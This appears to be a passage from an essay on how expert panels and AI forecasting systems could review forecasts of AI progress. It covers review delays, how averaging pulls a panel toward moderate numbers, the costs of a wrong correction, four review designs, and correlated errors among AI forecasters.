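The most practical objection to review is delay. Four leading AI companies released major models in the 25 days from November 17 to December 11, 2025. If time horizons double every 3.6 months, they roughly triple during a six-month review. But some parts of a forecast stay relevant longer. titotal objected to the assumption that each doubling takes 10% less time than the last, and that objection applied just as well after the next model came out. Reviewers can check such assumptions once and let the forecasters update the data themselves, and the forecast can stay public during the review.

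A panel's report may also suggest more agreement than its members have. If an official reads that a panel expects AGI in 2040, they can't tell whether every member said 2040 or half said 2030 and half said 2050. In the second case, the official should plan for both dates. Publishing each member's private forecasts from before and after the discussion would solve most of this problem and show who changed their mind. Reports from the One Hundred Year Study on AI don't show who changed their mind.

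Averaging pulls a panel's forecast toward moderate numbers even when no reviewer is being timid. Suppose five reviewers from different fields start at 50%, and each finds a separate piece of evidence that raises their estimate to 70%. Their average is 70%, but someone who knew all five pieces would multiply the odds by 7/3 five times, giving odds of 69 to 1, or a probability of almost 99%. If all five had read the same study, 70% would be right. Panelists therefore need to exchange their evidence and work out how much of it overlaps, because the average is the same in both cases.

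Governments may choose panel members for their politics. A government could appoint people who expect slow progress if it opposes regulation, or people who expect a catastrophe if it wants more. Open applications, fixed terms and public disclosure of financial interests make this harder. Having several panels that answer to different institutions, as Sarma and colleagues suggest, also makes it harder, since no single government could then appoint everyone.

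The hardest objection to answer is that most reviewers would have no forecasting record. AI researchers have little of the forecasting practice that superforecasters have, but they know more about AI. Sarma and colleagues find no empirical basis for deciding how much weight to give each group. An economist or ethicist who joins a panel may have neither the practice nor the knowledge.

Reviewers don't need a forecasting record to find an unsupported input or an arithmetic mistake, and other people can check what they find. But they can't check a reviewer's feeling that a forecast of 2029 should be 2034, so a panel that wants to change dates should first build a record on questions that resolve within six to 24 months. Even a good short-range record would be weak evidence that the panel can forecast AGI.

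### What a wrong correction costs

Suppose a government is deciding whether to prepare for AI that could automate most office work by 2030. Preparing costs 1 unit. If the AI arrives and the government is unprepared, it loses 8 units. The earlier rule divides the cost by the loss, so preparing is worthwhile if the chance of the AI arriving by then is above 1/8, or 12.5%.

Technologists put the chance at 30%. The expected loss without preparation is 0.3 × 8 = 2.4, so the government should prepare. A review panel then lowers the estimate to 10%. The expected loss falls to 0.8, which is less than the cost of preparing, and the government cancels its plans.

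| True chance | Expected cost of preparing | Expected cost of not preparing |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 1 | 2.4 |
| 10% | 1 | 0.8 |

If the technologists are right, a government that follows the panel loses an extra 1.4 units on average. If the panel is right and the technologists' forecast was too fast, a government that ignores the panel and prepares anyway wastes only 0.2 units, one-seventh as much.

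The government should therefore follow the panel only if it is at least 87.5% sure that 10% is the right figure and 30% is not. At 87.5%, the expected losses from following and ignoring the panel are equal (0.125 × 1.4 = 0.875 × 0.2). No existing panel on AI has a record that justifies so much trust. A panel that correctly raised an estimate from 10% to 30% would save the same 1.4 units, so reviewers who look only for excessive optimism would miss the more valuable correction.

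The answer changes if preparing costs 2 units. Following a wrong panel then costs 0.4 and ignoring a right one costs 1.2, so the government should follow the panel if it is more than 25% sure the panel is right. Sarma and colleagues give reasons to think people underestimate the cost of preparing. Premature rules can favor large companies that can afford to comply, and nobody can count the research they prevent. They also warn that the threat of catastrophe can justify almost any spending if officials consider only the size of the loss.

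The government can often make a decision without knowing which estimate is right. Training staff to test AI systems might cost 0.1 units and reduce the loss from 8 to 6. Even if the chance of that loss is only 10%, the training would save 0.2 units on average, twice its cost. A panel would help more by identifying such steps than by spending the same months debating whether the chance is 10% or 30%. Refining the estimate matters only when the probability could fall on either side of the break-even point. Lowering it from 60% to 20% in the first example would not change the decision.

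### Four ways to organize a review

A panel could publish its own forecast, audit other people's assumptions, or write questions and score the answers. Governments could also rely on critics who publish whatever they find. The table compares these designs.

| Design | Speed | Independence | Access to laboratory data | Accountability for errors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel issues its own number | Months | Depends on who appoints it | Possible under confidentiality | Clear for near dates, but members share the blame |
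| Panel audits assumptions and publishes dissent | Weeks or months per model | Good if forecasters can't veto findings | Possible under confidentiality | Others can check each finding |
| Panel sets questions and scores forecasters | Weeks to set questions, 6–24 months to score them | Good if the scorers don't compete | Needed only for questions about internal progress | Strong for near dates |
| Open criticism without a panel | Days or weeks | Free of appointments, but critics have interests too | Usually none | Weak, since nobody has to reply |

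The first design gives officials what they usually ask for, but it depends most on the panel's forecasting skill, for which there is the least evidence. An official number may also influence events more than the forecast it replaces.

An audit uses the skills that reviewers from other fields already have. An economist can examine the assumed speed of adoption, and a statistician can test whether a curve fits. Reviewers can publish their dissent, so they don't have to resolve disputes that only future events can settle. Private data would also be most useful in an audit. In METR's study of Anthropic, the company let outsiders examine such data on the condition that they keep some of it secret. After a workshop with 22 experts on modeling AI's risks, Jackson and colleagues likewise recommend disclosing different amounts to different audiences. They also want lasting institutions that keep models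 up to date, because an audit soon becomes less useful if the model is no longer updated.

Scoring gives forecasters a reason to be accurate and shows which of them to trust on near-term questions. Companies could make the questions more informative by reporting, in a standard form, the share of code or experiments their AI agents complete. But a scoring panel can do little about a bad model whose first prediction can't be checked until 2035, so scoring works better with an audit than as a replacement for one.

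Public critics found the FrontierMath problem and the faults in the *AI 2027* model without a panel, but they also make confident mistakes. In February 2026, *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* argued that progress was leveling off or possibly linear. By November, METR had measured time horizons that doubled every 3.6 months. Nobody keeps a systematic record of which critics were right, so a reader in February had little basis for choosing between the paper and the trend it criticized.

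Forecasters sometimes grade their own predictions. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, published in February, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated that measurable progress had moved at about 65% of the pace in their scenario. Averaging individual predictions instead of categories of predictions gave 75%, but they considered this a worse measure. By July, new data had raised their main estimate to about 75%. Publishing both February figures was honest, but a less careful forecaster could report only the better grade. An independent scorer would choose the method before seeing the results.

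### AI systems as reviewers

AI systems could remove much of the delay. Hiring a team of superforecasters takes weeks and costs thousands of dollars, according to *The AI Forecasting Agenda*. In a test described in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, a system from the company FutureSearch took five minutes to estimate a 7% chance that respiratory infections in the United States would halve by 2040, and it gave its reasons. *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI forecasting company Preseen, estimates that a language model can do in half an hour the research that takes a person a week.

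The best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best people on ordinary questions. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) compares ten professional forecasters with the ten best bots on Metaculus. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In the second quarter of 2025, they had led by 20 points. For an event that happens, a 20-point lead is equivalent to forecasting a 70% chance when the bots forecast 57%, while a 0.26-point lead is equivalent to 70% against 69.8%. Four of the professionals still beat every individual bot.

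Other comparisons support this. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* reports that AI systems took first, second and fifth place in the summer's Metaculus Cup. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result, although the superforecasters in that comparison last made predictions in 2024.

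Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* disputes that result. Good Judgment has an interest in the answer because it sells superforecasters' predictions. But it points out that AI systems that rely on market prices change their forecasts when the market moves, even if the market is overreacting. An AI reviewer that starts from the Metaculus date for AGI is therefore not an independent check on that date.

AI systems, like people, are weak at forecasting AI. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* recounts that in the summer of 2026, the best human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year. OpenAI announced a solution in September. Telling an AI forecaster to assume that AGI is coming soon doesn't help much, because the forecaster raises all its AI estimates without working out the consequences. Some of the questions officials most need answered are conditional,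 such as what would happen to a timeline if governments restricted chips, and about a year ago AI systems were also clearly worse at these.

The choice of system also affects the answer. *Scientific reasoning does not reliably translate into scientific forecasting in frontier AI* (2026) compared several models' forecasts of AI benchmark scores, and DeepSeek R1 consistently predicted smaller gains and earlier plateaus. A panel could make its review more skeptical just by choosing that model.

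Consulting several models helps less than consulting several people. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.77, while the usual figure among people is 0.1 to 0.3. If n forecasters have errors of similar size and each pair has correlation r, averaging them reduces random error only as much as averaging this many independent forecasters:

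n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

Three models with a correlation of 0.77 are equivalent to about 1.2 independent forecasters, and ten are equivalent to about 1.3. Ten people with a correlation of 0.2 are equivalent to 3.6. Using better models may not solve this problem. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that more accurate models were more likely to make the same mistakes, as were models from the same developer. Adding weaker models does not solve it either, since a team of all 274 Metaculus bots trailed the professionals by 12 points.

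Shared errors do less harm when people can check the AI's work. A model can compare a forecast's written description with its code, test hundreds of combinations of inputs, or find inconsistent forecasts, such as a group giving an event a higher chance by 2070 than by 2100. A person can then confirm each finding. A panel could also publish AI forecasts and reasons next to its members' own. Bright Line Watch's *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026) does this for expert forecasts about American democracy.

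Reviewers would still have to disclose who made the AI and who profits from its forecasts. Many forecasting systems run on models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, which all have a financial interest in what governments believe about AI's future. The companies that build the forecasting systems have financial interests too. FutureSearch bets on the prediction market Kalshi when its AI's forecast suggests a price is wrong, and one of Preseen's developers turned $35 into $1.94 million there in seven months, Hindustan Times reports. These profits are some evidence of skill, but a company with a large bet on an AI milestone would gain if an official review moved the price in its favor. A panel should therefore require the company either to disclose the bet or to let someone else review that forecast.
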